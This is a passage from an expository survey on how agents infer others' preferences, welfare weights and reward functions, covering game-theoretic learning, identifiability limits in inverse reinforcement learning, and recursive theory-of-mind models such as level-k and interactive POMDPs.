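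|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 45 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 4,950 | 100,000,000 |

By the time the pool holds 100 outcomes, a player can have met at most 1% of the possible games but has had ample time to see opponents choose between most pairs of outcomes. Kimbrough and colleagues prove that when α is between 2 and T, preference learners eventually know almost every preference, while game-by-game learners almost always face new games. The preference learners who anticipate later players' choices and play the best response take over the population. If α is below 2, new outcomes arrive too quickly for either kind of learner to keep up, and if it is above T, game-by-game learners have time to catch up.

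The result holds even if game-by-game learners play perfectly the second time they see a game, and even if learning preferences has a small fixed cost. But it depends on game-by-game learners having no good response ready for new games. Kimbrough and colleagues concede that if the population contained a rule for every possible set of responses to new games, one that happened to have the right responses would be unbeatable, and would win outright if learning preferences had any cost. They consider such a population implausible.

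People also played a two-player version with 90 rounds and anonymous, random pairing. First movers showed highly significant learning of the second movers' preferences, but no significant learning of specific games. Those who reported fewer autism-spectrum behaviours on two questionnaires tended to learn faster. The experiment was designed to reward learning preferences, so it shows that people can do this when it is useful, but not how often they do it otherwise.

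Qi and Vul object that the players in Robalino and Robson's 2016 version of the model only memorise preferences. When a new outcome appears, they have to learn everyone's attitude to it from scratch, whereas an agent that has inferred λ can immediately predict choices in a completely new game. This is true, but the λ agent has information the other players lack, because it can see what each outcome pays its opponent. If Bob doesn't know what a new outcome pays Alice, he can't apply the formula to it. Memorising preferences also requires no assumption about why Alice prefers one outcome to another, so it still works if her motives don't fit a single welfare weight.

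### Bayesian players that infer only a rule

When the game never changes, Bob can ignore Alice's motives and just estimate how she responds to him. *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta et al., 2023) does this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that resembles the Give-Keep game with both players moving at once. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player r.

The opponent's rule has two unknowns, p and q. The opponent cooperates with probability p if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if the other player defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, while unconditional cooperation has both at 1. In an unchanging game, an agent that has a fixed λ and does not model its partner always has p = q, because it cooperates at the same rate whatever its partner last did. The two-number rule therefore describes a reciprocating partner better.

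The Bayesian player starts with a uniform prior over an 11 × 11 grid of values for p and q. If c was its own probability of cooperating in the previous round, it calculates the likelihood of cooperation as:

P(cooperate | p, q) = p × c + q × (1 − c)

It then uses the most probable pair as its own strategy in the next round. Patra and colleagues call this Bayesian tit-for-tat. The formula uses the player's earlier probability of cooperating instead of its actual move, which discards some information.

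With a uniform prior, a single observation can have a large effect. Each player cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first round. If the opponent cooperates, the most probable pair is p = q = 1, and if it defects, the most probable pair is p = q = 0. Two Bayesian tit-for-tat players, each trying to copy a strategy that the other doesn't have, therefore lock into cooperation a quarter of the time, lock into defection a quarter of the time, and otherwise behave roughly as if they were tossing coins. Patra and colleagues approximate each player's average payoff as (r − 1)/2 per round, half of what steady cooperation would bring.

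Even so, with r = 2 and fairly short games, a population using the strategy resists invasion by most fixed rules for which p + q is above 1. Unconditional defectors also cannot invade it when r is above 2 and games are long, although the strategy cannot invade a population of defectors. A variant that cooperates less than its estimate implies can resist more rules when r is low, while a more generous variant does better when cooperation is very beneficial.

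Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, added a second set of payoffs, with r equal to 10 in a rich state and 2 in a poor state. Any defection in the rich state moves the players to the poor one. Bayesian tit-for-tat outcompeted 10 of 16 simple rules when only mutual cooperation could restore the rich state, 9 when the state recovered automatically, and 8 when recovery required at least one player to cooperate.

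Bayesian tit-for-tat did not resist unconditional cooperators, because two players using it sometimes defect against each other and so earn less. To isolate its effect on cooperation, the researchers removed every rule that played tit-for-tat or cooperated unconditionally in the rich state. Adding Bayesian tit-for-tat to the remaining eight rules then raised cooperation in a population that began as defectors, although in one setting the increase was small unless mutation frequently introduced the strategy. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for a population without the strategy's strongest cooperative competitors.

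Adding the second state also makes a rule harder to infer, because the Bayesian player now has four unknowns and its observations in the rich state don't change its estimates for the poor one. A single welfare weight, λ, would apply in both states. If we consider only one round and ignore mistakes, an agent cooperates when λ × r is greater than 1, so λ must be above 0.1 in the rich state and above 0.5 in the poor one. If Alice cooperates in the poor state, Bob can predict that she will also cooperate in the rich state, even if he has never seen her play there. This prediction would fail if she were following a rule that treated the two states differently.

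### Rules that carry over to new settings

Some rules are more general than tit-for-tat, such as "patrol the room anticlockwise", which applies in any room. Jha and colleagues tested whether such rules carry over to new settings, using ROTE, their system for modelling other agents as short programs. ROTE asks a language model for programs that always do the same thing in the same situation, then allows for a small chance that the agent departs from the program. It favours short programs, on the grounds that a simple explanation of past behaviour is more likely to hold in the future.

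The first tests used a grid world where agents followed ten handwritten programs, such as patrolling or finding all the green blocks. Ten people also acted out these behaviours. ROTE predicted the next action more accurately than a neural network trained to imitate the agents, a language model asked directly, and AutoToM. It predicted people's next actions about as accurately as human observers did.

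To test transfer, the researchers showed ROTE 20 steps of an agent's behaviour in one grid and asked it to predict the agent's next 10 actions in a different grid, without updating the programs' probabilities. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of every other method, so rules can transfer to new surroundings. This kind of transfer differs from Qi and Vul's because the layout changed but the incentives didn't. A program that moves an agent up whenever possible runs in any grid, but it can't predict what the agent would do if it started being rewarded for moving down.

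The comparison with inverse planning also needs some caution, because AutoToM ran here on open-weight models of 8 to 16 billion parameters instead of the more capable GPT-4o used in its original tests, and most of the agents in the grid world really were following scripts. ROTE also had weaknesses where one would expect a goal to matter. It predicted repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, better than human observers did, but people were much better at predicting someone whose task was to move all the pink blocks to a corner. People were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol, so goals don't explain the whole gap.

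In a household simulator, ROTE again beat the other methods at predicting which of 19 tools an agent would use next. These agents ran on language models and were given no program to follow. Forcing ROTE's programs into a strict list of states and transitions made its predictions significantly worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

ROTE has a clearer advantage in speed over long sequences. Its first prediction is slower than prompting a language model directly, because it has to write and weigh the programs. It can then run the same programs for any number of steps, while the other methods based on language models generate new text at every step.

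### The cost of working with utilities

A utility maximiser has to work out a response to each partner, which takes more effort than always taking the same action. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton asked when evolution would favour making that effort. Their players already know each other's utility functions, so the results account only for the effort of using those functions, not of inferring them.

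A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot displace it. In a single game, if the calculation needed to optimise lowers an agent's fitness even slightly, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is a fixed action. A selfish optimiser in that population would choose the same action but have lower fitness because of the calculation.

When there are several games, a player that relies on fixed actions may need a different one for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalise such a player for every distinct action it uses, and penalise an optimiser once for its welfare weight and once for the ability to optimise. In one set of simulations, the penalty was 0.001 for each action or welfare weight and 0.00001 for the ability to optimise. A player using two actions therefore had a total penalty of 0.002, compared with 0.00101 for an optimiser. By the same formula,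 a player using ten actions would have a penalty of 0.01, while the optimiser's would stay the same.

The simulations used pairs of games in which each player's action either helped or harmed the other player. With these penalties, the population usually ended up as optimisers, which were altruistic if the helpful effects were strong enough and spiteful if the harmful effects were. Players that always took the same action still won when the two games were nearly identical or when one of them came up only once in 20,000 plays.

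The researchers set the penalty per action to roughly the smallest value that reliably produced optimisers, and they acknowledge that it may look unrealistically large compared with the penalty for optimising. They argue that an agent develops the ability to optimise only once, whereas it has to learn a separate habit for each context and recognise when to use it. Kimbrough and colleagues similarly argue that a player who learns game by game has to remember every game, while a preference learner only has to remember pairs of outcomes.

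### When knowing the partner changes the choice

An accurate model of a partner is useless to an agent if it doesn't affect what the agent does. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of predicting a partner from the effect of caring about it. The paper uses active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions to reach preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty.

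Their agents multiply their own payoff by 1 − s and their partner's by s, which is equivalent to a welfare weight of s/(1 − s). At s = 0.5, both payoffs count equally. When learning is switched on, an agent infers its partner's general tendency to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it acts, and its s. Each hypothesis about a partner therefore combines a behavioural rule with a utility function.

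The agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Learning produced no mutual cooperation between two selfish agents. The payoffs more or less guarantee this, because the agents considered only the current round.

Agents with some concern for their partner did respond to what they learned. When one agent's level of concern (s) was 0.4 and its partner's was 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% of rounds, the largest gain in that experiment. Albarracin and colleagues describe the effect as modest. It was much larger when both agents had a moderate s of 0.4, with mutual cooperation rising from 28.5% without learning to 53.0% with it. Some of the effect may not come from better prediction, because switching on learning also gives the agents a motive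 to explore.

Two agents with s = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. When paired with a selfish agent, though, an agent with s = 0.6 kept cooperating and scored about 5 points less per round than its partner. It could learn that its partner was selfish, but it could not withdraw its help because its concern for the partner was fixed. A Bayesian Reciprocator can withdraw its help because its welfare weight depends on its belief about the partner.

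Knowing a partner's rule mattered most when the agent planned ahead. An agent with s = 0.3 cooperated with tit-for-tat in 47.0% of rounds when it considered only the current round, and in 94.7% when it also considered the next one. Its average payoff rose by 0.52 points per round. The agent had learned that tit-for-tat would almost certainly answer cooperation with cooperation. Considering the next round made little difference against the other fixed strategies, because their next moves hardly depended on the agent's.

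## When different utility functions produce the same behaviour

Under the slip model, Alice's first gift didn't help Bob tell a Reciprocator from an Altruist. The same happens whenever two utility functions give the same probability to everything he sees her do. Their likelihoods cancel, which leaves:

P(type 1 | actions) ÷ P(type 2 | actions) = P(type 1) ÷ P(type 2)

The right-hand side contains only the prior, so Bob's odds stay the same however long he watches. A utility function is identifiable if an observer who saw enough behaviour could distinguish it from the alternatives. Identifiability depends partly on which situations Bob sees Alice in and what he already knows about her.

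Some failures of identifiability are harmless. If Alice always picks the best outcome, multiplying all her utilities by 10 or adding 5 to each changes none of her choices. The new numbers describe the same preferences, so Bob doesn't need to know which version is right.

In other cases, the utility functions differ in ways that would change behaviour in another game. In Albarracin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If Alice expects Bob to cooperate, she values cooperating at 3 + 3λ and defecting at 5, so she cooperates only if her welfare weight λ is above 2/3. If she expects him to defect, the values are 5λ and 1 + λ, so she cooperates only if λ is above 1/4. An Alice with a λ of −0.1 and an Alice with a λ of −10 will therefore both defect every time, which is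 why Qi and Vul's agents could not measure spite in such games. The two would behave differently if Alice could give up 1 point to destroy 2 of Bob's, because she would do so only if λ were below −1/2.

### Narrowing down a welfare weight

When Alice can give up c so that Bob gains g, her utility from giving is λg − c, where λ is the weight she puts on Bob's gain. She therefore gives only if λ is above c/g, and Bob can infer from her choice whether λ is above or below that ratio. Suppose her λ is 0.4, she makes no mistakes, and Bob knows only that λ is between −1 and 1.

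| Cost to Alice | Gift to Bob | Ratio c/g | Alice's choice | Range left for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | keep | −1 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | give | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.375 | give | 0.375 to 0.5 |

Three choices reduce the width of the range from 2 to 0.125. Bob would learn nothing from a fourth game with a ratio of 0.2, since he already knows that Alice would give.

Bob would also learn nothing by repeating the first game if Alice never slips, because every λ below 0.5 predicts that she will keep again. If she slips 5% of the time, repetition does protect him from being misled by an accident. Starting from even odds, he would be 95% sure that λ is below 0.5 after one "keep" and 99.7% sure after two. But he would have no more reason than before to favour 0.49 over 0.01.

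Under softmax, Bob learns more from repeated choices, because the rate at which Alice gives depends on how much she prefers giving. But with only two actions, that rate depends on a single number, β(λg − c), where β is the precision of her choices. If Bob doesn't know β, very different values of λ can fit the same rate.

| λ | β | P(give) when 1 point buys Bob 3 | P(give) when 1 point buys Bob 5 |
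|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Bob could watch the first game a million times without learning whether Alice is a careless egoist or a careful agent with some concern for him, but he could probably find out from a few dozen rounds of the second game.

### Probing and what it costs

If Bob has some control over the choices Alice faces, he can pick the ones he will learn most from. Suppose he thinks her λ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. He can propose one of two projects, each of which earns him 10 points if Alice agrees to it. She would lose 1 point on the first project and 5 on the second.

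Alice accepts the cheap project if λ is above 0.1, so Bob expects to earn 9 points. Because he is already fairly sure of her answer, it gives him only 0.47 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from a fair coin toss. She accepts the expensive project if λ is above 0.5, so her answer gives him a full bit, but he expects to earn only 5 points. He gives up 4 points on average to learn about half a bit more, which makes sense only if he will meet Alice again and can use what he learns to earn more than 4 extra points.

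Bob can also use his own moves as probes. An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave identically as long as Bob cooperates, so he has to defect to tell them apart. Suppose he is selfish and 10 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above remain. He defects once, then cooperates while he waits to see Alice's reply. If she is playing tit-for-tat, he gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and cooperation resumes, so he loses 1 point compared with cooperating throughout. If she cooperates unconditionally, he can defect for the last eight rounds and gain 18 points. Probing therefore gives him a higher expected score than cooperating throughout if he assigns unconditional cooperation a probability above 1/19.

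Bob loses much more by probing if the alternative to an unconditional cooperator is a player who never forgives. Defecting against such a player loses him 16 points over the 10 rounds, and probing raises his expected score only if the probability that he faces an unconditional cooperator is above 4/9. Bob needs some idea of which types are possible before he can judge whether probing is safe.

### Rewards the observer cannot see

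So far Bob has known Alice's payoff from every action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually has to infer these payoffs too, from behaviour in an environment where actions have lasting effects. This creates another ambiguity. Suppose Alice receives 10 for reaching an exit. If she also gained 5 whenever she entered the kitchen and lost 5 whenever she left it, she would take the same routes, because the gains and losses cancel on any path that starts and ends outside the kitchen.

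In general, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′ produces such a reward, where Φ assigns any number to each state and γ is the discount on future rewards. Along a path, each Φ is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so in the long run only −Φ(start) remains. This term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't change their ranking. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour alone identifies rewards only up to this kind of "shaping", however rich the data. To narrow down the reward further, the observer needs extra assumptions or behaviour from environments that work differently.

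Other players make utility functions harder to identify. Suppose Alice and Bob always drive on the left. Alice may want to be on the same side as Bob, or she may simply like the left. Both explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, but if Bob moved to the right, she would follow him in the first case and stay on the left in the second. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A single observed equilibrium constrains Alice's rewards only for the actions Bob actually takes, so the inferred rewards can describe a game about avoiding each other when the real game is about coordinating. Agents that play an equilibrium of the inferred game may do very badly in the real one. In the worst case, a player could gain on the order of 1/(1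 − γ) by switching strategy, the same scale as the total reward at stake.

Occasional mistakes help an observer infer rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi also consider players who respond to each other with softmax choices, so that every action happens sometimes. In their simulations of simple games, the rewards inferred from such play were closer to the true ones and introduced no new pure equilibria, meaning equilibria without randomised choices. Even so, there are more unknowns than observations. If Alice and Bob each have two actions in a given state, Alice's reward has four entries, one for each combination of actions, but her behaviour gives only two conditions on those entries. An observer can at best recover her average reward for each of her own actions, given how Bob tends to play.

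Alice's reward is easier to identify if it is the sum of a part that depends on her action and a part that depends on Bob's. The Give-Keep game has this form, because giving lowers her reward by 1 whatever Bob does. The prisoner's dilemma above does not, because defecting gains her 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that rewards of this form are identifiable up to a constant, provided that the observer sees play under sufficiently different conditions. Changing Bob's strategy can create such conditions, because it changes what Alice's actions lead to, and it is often easier than changing the environment. If the data are insufficient for identification, an observer can still report every reward function that fits them, as *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) proposes.

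The conditions an observer sees must differ enough, as well as be numerous enough. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out that with two states and two actions for each player, the observer has to see three rival strategies and two versions of how actions change the state. Rivals who enter a market with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would technically be enough, but the observer would learn almost nothing from the data. If the spread between strategies is 10 times smaller, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to reach the same precision, and about 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals jointly. Cautious probing with small changes in Bob's behaviour may therefore lose little each time, but it takes a great many repetitions to reveal anything.

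Liu and Lin's example is competition between American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters they examined, so they had little data on how American behaves without it. Even the most precisely measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had a confidence interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

### Separating altruism from private rewards

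If Bob knows neither Alice's λ nor what she enjoys, he may mistake one for the other. Suppose she regularly carries ingredients to him in a shared kitchen, and her behaviour shows that this is worth 1 point to her overall. It is worth 2 points to Bob. She may enjoy the task (private reward 1, λ = 0), be indifferent to it but care about Bob (private reward 0, λ = 0.5), or dislike it but care about him a great deal (private reward −1, λ = 1). In each case, her private reward plus λ times Bob's 2 points equals 1.

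If Alice is instead in a kitchen with Carol, who gets nothing from having ingredients brought to her, the task is worth 1, 0 and −1 to Alice under the three explanations, so her behaviour will show which is right. This assumes that Bob's and Carol's own rewards are known. If they are not, an observer also has to watch Bob and Carol with different partners.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a theorem and an algorithm. Each agent i in a group of n has an "intrinsic" reward r, which is what it wants for itself, and an altruism level λ. Its full reward is:

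R(i) = r(i) + λ(i) × (average of r over the other n − 1 members)

The formula has the additive form that made identification possible for Freihaut and Ramponi. It also assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that an agent's λ is the same whoever it is with. The second assumption rules out Bayesian Reciprocators.

If the observer sees only one group, shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even when every λ is known. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the observer sees each agent in two groups, and the agent's partners behave differently enough in the two, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Three groups are enough if there is one more agent than the game has players. In a two-player game, the groups would be Alice and Bob, Bob and Carol, and Alice and Carol. The proof assumes softmax play of known precision,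 and in practice it is hard to check whether the partners' behaviour differs enough.

The more direct of Villin and Dimitrakakis's two algorithms computes how agents with each candidate set of rewards would play against each other, then compares the result with the data. The other first estimates each agent's strategy from its actions, then favours rewards under which that strategy would be close to a softmax response to the other agents. On their main set of random games, the direct method took 6,200 seconds and the two-step method took 384.

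Those games had 3 players, 512 states and 5 actions. Four agents played in all four possible groups of three, and each agent's λ was drawn at random from −5 to 5. The table gives the error in the inferred λ, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Every method used the same total amount of data.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
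| MAMQL, an earlier method | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method | – | 3.313 |

For the two-step method, using varied groups cut the error in λ by more than 90% and the error in intrinsic rewards to about a seventh. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group. Since one group does not uniquely determine the rewards, some of that accuracy probably came from the prior and the limits placed on λ and r. The direct method was less reliable in four-player games, where its errors grew as the data increased.

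A second experiment tested what happens when someone acts on the inferred rewards. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver soup, one to cook it and one to do both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set from −8 to 8.

| Rewards inferred by | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's welfare |
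|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

The last column compares the chef's welfare with its welfare if the AI had known the true rewards. Using MAMQL's estimates, the researchers could increase the AI's altruism without making the chef any better off, and sometimes the chef was worse off, because the AI was trying to help based on a wrong idea of what the chef wanted.

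These results are strong evidence that varied groups help, because the comparison between one group and several holds the algorithm and the amount of data fixed. They are weaker evidence about people, because the simulated agents made softmax choices with a fixed λ, just as the theory assumes. The earlier methods also could not use data from several groups.

### Preferences or irrationality

So far we have assumed that Bob knows roughly how Alice turns her preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what he could learn without this knowledge. They assume he knows the environment and can already predict everything Alice will do. He must split her behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and includes all her biases.

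The trouble is that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. Here are some pairs that reproduce Alice's actions exactly:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Pursues rewards, with ordinary human biases | What Alice really wants |
| The same planner applied to the reverse of any reward function | The reverse of what Alice really wants |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
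| Ignores rewards and does whatever Alice does | 0 for everything |

In the second row, Alice wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is systematically bad at getting it. Since all the pairs predict the same actions in every situation, Bob can't separate them by varying the ratio c/g, probing her, or introducing her to Carol. However he chooses to act on Alice's behalf, he will fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some compatible reward function.

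Preferring the simplest explanation probably wouldn't favour the first row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function. Any pair has to contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and the last two rows contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The second row needs only a couple more minus signs than the first. The first row is probably longer than the last two because it also has to specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. They offer this claim about the first row as a conjecture, supported by evidence such as disagreement between cultures about how to explain the same behaviour.

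Critics reply that the same argument would apply to physics, where one could reverse the laws and add a compensating reversal elsewhere in the theory, yet scientists successfully use simplicity to choose between theories. The objection is partly right, because a few extra symbols can matter. If each additional bit of program length halves the prior probability, a pair that is 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely. But which pair is longer, and by how much, depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge for comparisons of this kind. An advantage that comes from the choice of language is a poor basis for deciding what Alice wants.

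The comparison with physics also misses a difference in purpose. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either of two equivalent theories, but someone who wants to help Alice has to know whether to give her more of something or less. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out what they want.

Another objection is that people don't maximise a reward function, even imperfectly, so there is no correct pair to find. That may well be true of people, but it supports the conclusion that behaviour alone won't reveal such a pair. The objection doesn't apply to a simulated agent whose program contains an explicit λ.

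Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. In most of the simulations described so far, the designer supplies such assumptions by specifying the choice model and the list of possible utility functions, which together rule out the strange pairs in the table.

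### What a prior can settle

A prior lets Bob choose between utility functions that the available data can't distinguish, but his choice depends on what he or his designer assumed, not on anything Alice did.

A uniform prior does not avoid this. Suppose Alice defects in the prisoner's dilemma even when she expects Bob to defect, so her λ is below 1/4. If Bob began with a uniform prior from −2 to 2, his average estimate of λ is about −0.88. If his prior ran from −1 to 1, his average estimate is about −0.38. He has seen the same behaviour in both cases, but Alice seems more than twice as spiteful in the first because of where he set the limits.

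With thousands of unknown rewards, a vague prior can make inference fail altogether. Villin and Dimitrakakis also varied the width of their prior over reward parameters. Both of their algorithms performed poorly when this prior was very narrow or very wide, and when it was nearly uniform, the algorithms' estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. The prior over the precision of the agents' choices mattered much less.

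A designer can check which conclusions depend on the prior by changing it and rerunning the inference. If two priors give different answers and more data of the same kind doesn't make them agree, the data don't identify that part of the utility function. The disagreement may not matter while the game stays the same, since both answers predict that Alice will defect. But suppose she can now give up 1 point to destroy 2 of Bob's, which she will do if λ is below −1/2. Until Bob sees her choice, he has no evidence about whether it is, so the probability he assigns depends on his prior, and is 67% with the wider one and 40% with the narrower one.

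## When the other agent is also drawing inferences

Alice's choices can depend on what she thinks of Bob. A Reciprocator gives to partners it trusts and keeps when it doesn't trust them. So when Alice keeps, Bob can't work out how likely a Reciprocator would have been to do the same unless he knows what she believed about him at the time. Those beliefs are private, so he has to infer them too, while she is inferring his.

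### The same action after a different history

When Alice moved first, one "keep" raised Bob's probability that she was Selfish to 0.86. Suppose instead that Bob moves first and keeps, and then Alice keeps too.

If Bob ignores her beliefs, he assumes that a Reciprocator would have given, and he arrives at 0.86 again. If he takes her beliefs into account, he first works out how his own move changed her opinion of him. She had the same prior and saw him keep, so she now thinks he is Selfish with probability 0.86 and a Reciprocator with probability 0.09. Because 0.09 is below the threshold of 1/3, a Reciprocator in her position would have intended to keep.

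| Type | Prior | Intended action after Bob keeps | Posterior after "keep" | Posterior after "give" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reciprocator | 0.50 | keep | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Altruistic | 0.25 | give | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | keep | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Her "keep" now counts only against the Altruistic type. If she gives instead, Bob concludes that she is probably Altruistic, because neither of the other types would have meant to help someone who had just looked selfish. As a Reciprocator, he then stops giving to her.

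Modelling the other player's beliefs helps most after someone keeps by mistake. Suppose both players are Reciprocators and Bob's first "keep" was a slip. Alice keeps in reply, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to 0.66, and he gives. For Alice, that gift exactly cancels his earlier "keep", so her belief returns to 0.5 and she gives too. If both players ignored each other's beliefs, Bob would take her reply for selfishness and keep again, Alice would take that as confirmation that he is selfish, and each further "keep" would make cooperation harder to restart. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that players without recursive theory of mind cannot tell a justified refusal to help from a selfish one.

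Longer exchanges need longer chains of reasoning. To interpret Bob's next move, Alice has to know how he interpreted her "keep", which depends on how he thought she had interpreted his.

### Levels of reasoning

A common solution is to cut the chain off at a fixed depth. In level-k models, a level-0 player does something simple without modelling anyone, a level-1 player responds as well as it can to a level-0 player, and so on.

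*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) applies this idea to a stag hunt. Two hunters move along a line of 16 positions. Either can catch a rabbit alone, but catching the more valuable stag requires both. A first-order hunter ignores the other's goals, and each higher order responds to the one below it. Pairs of low-order hunters end up at the rabbit, and pairs of high-order hunters end up at the stag.

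A hunter does best when it reasons one order above its partner, so it uses Bayes' rule to infer the partner's order from the partner's moves. To keep the problem finite, each hunter assumes a maximum order for its partner. In a simulation where these maximums were 4 and 3, the more sophisticated hunter had inferred the other's limit after about 20 moves.

Six people then played a version in a grid maze, with computer partners that either favoured rabbits or persisted with the stag. A model in which people inferred their partner's order and adjusted to it explained their choices better than one in which they kept a fixed order. The best-fitting maximum was 5, but this is weak evidence about how deeply people can reason, because the computer partners never went above order 5 and deeper reasoning had no use. Studies of one-shot games usually find between one and a half and two steps, although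 they define a step differently.

Depth of reasoning also makes utility functions harder to identify. Yoshida and colleagues show that a self-interested player who reasons deeply can behave, at equilibrium, exactly like a shallow player whose utility function includes concern for its partner. An observer who underestimates a partner's depth may therefore mistake self-interest for altruism. The two players behave differently before equilibrium, because only the deep reasoner changes its strategy as it learns about its partner.

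Extra depth is useful in some games but not in others. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated learners at levels 0 to 4. A level-0 learner tracks how often its opponent picks each option. A level-1 learner models a level-0 learner's changing beliefs. Learners at level 2 and above must also infer which lower level they are facing.

In hide-and-seek, where one player's gain is the other's loss, deeper learners beat shallower ones. Their advantage shrank as the gap in levels grew, because a deeper learner has more unknowns to infer and predicts less accurately. In an evolutionary simulation of this game, level 4 learners took over the population.

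The other game was the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Going beyond level 2 brought no benefit in this game, and evolution produced a mixture of levels 1 and 2. Two level-0 learners failed to coordinate, as did two level-1 learners. Two level-2 learners succeeded by misjudging each other. One took its partner for level 0 and the other took its partner for level 1, so they behaved like a mixed pair.

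These learners had to infer a partner's beliefs, but not how much the partner cared about them. Devaine and colleagues note that in a prisoner's dilemma their agents would defect at every level of reasoning. Deeper reasoning alone therefore doesn't produce cooperation in that game.

### Planning with nested beliefs

Level-k models suit small games. For agents that must also learn about their surroundings, the standard framework is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a planning problem in which an agent cannot see the state directly, so it plans using probabilities over the possible states. The interactive version adds to the state hypotheses about the other agents, including what they believe.

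In their example, one door hides a prize worth 10 and another hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Bob can open a door, or lose 1 to listen for a growl, which he places on the correct side 85% of the time. Alice has the same choice, and whenever either of them opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. If Bob hears two growls from the left but Alice opened a door between them, the first growl is no evidence of where the tiger is now. Bob can get some evidence of whether she opened one by listening for a creak and by estimating what she had heard, since she is unlikely to risk a door until she is fairly sure. With an ordinary POMDP, Bob would treat Alice as noise that opens doors at a fixed rate, and would never learn anything about her.

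In the interactive version, Bob does the following for each hypothesis about Alice:

1. Predict her action from her supposed beliefs and preferences.
2. Predict what she will observe as a result, and update her supposed beliefs.
3. Reweight the hypothesis by how well it fits what he himself observes.

Unlimited nesting of beliefs makes exact computation impossible, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the levels from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. With M hypotheses at each of l levels, the agent has to solve on the order of Mˡ planning problems. Ten hypotheses at each of three levels give about 1,000 problems, each of which may be hard to solve.

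*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses sampling to reduce the computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the other agent plans as if it could see the state of the world, which allows a solution in polynomial time. With either method, an agent may still fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does, a limit that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge. Adding a level of reasoning helps only until the agent meets an opponent who reasons more deeply still. An agent that was optimal against every opponent would have to model opponents who were modelling it, which leads to a contradiction like the one in the halting problem.

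### One belief state for each set of observers

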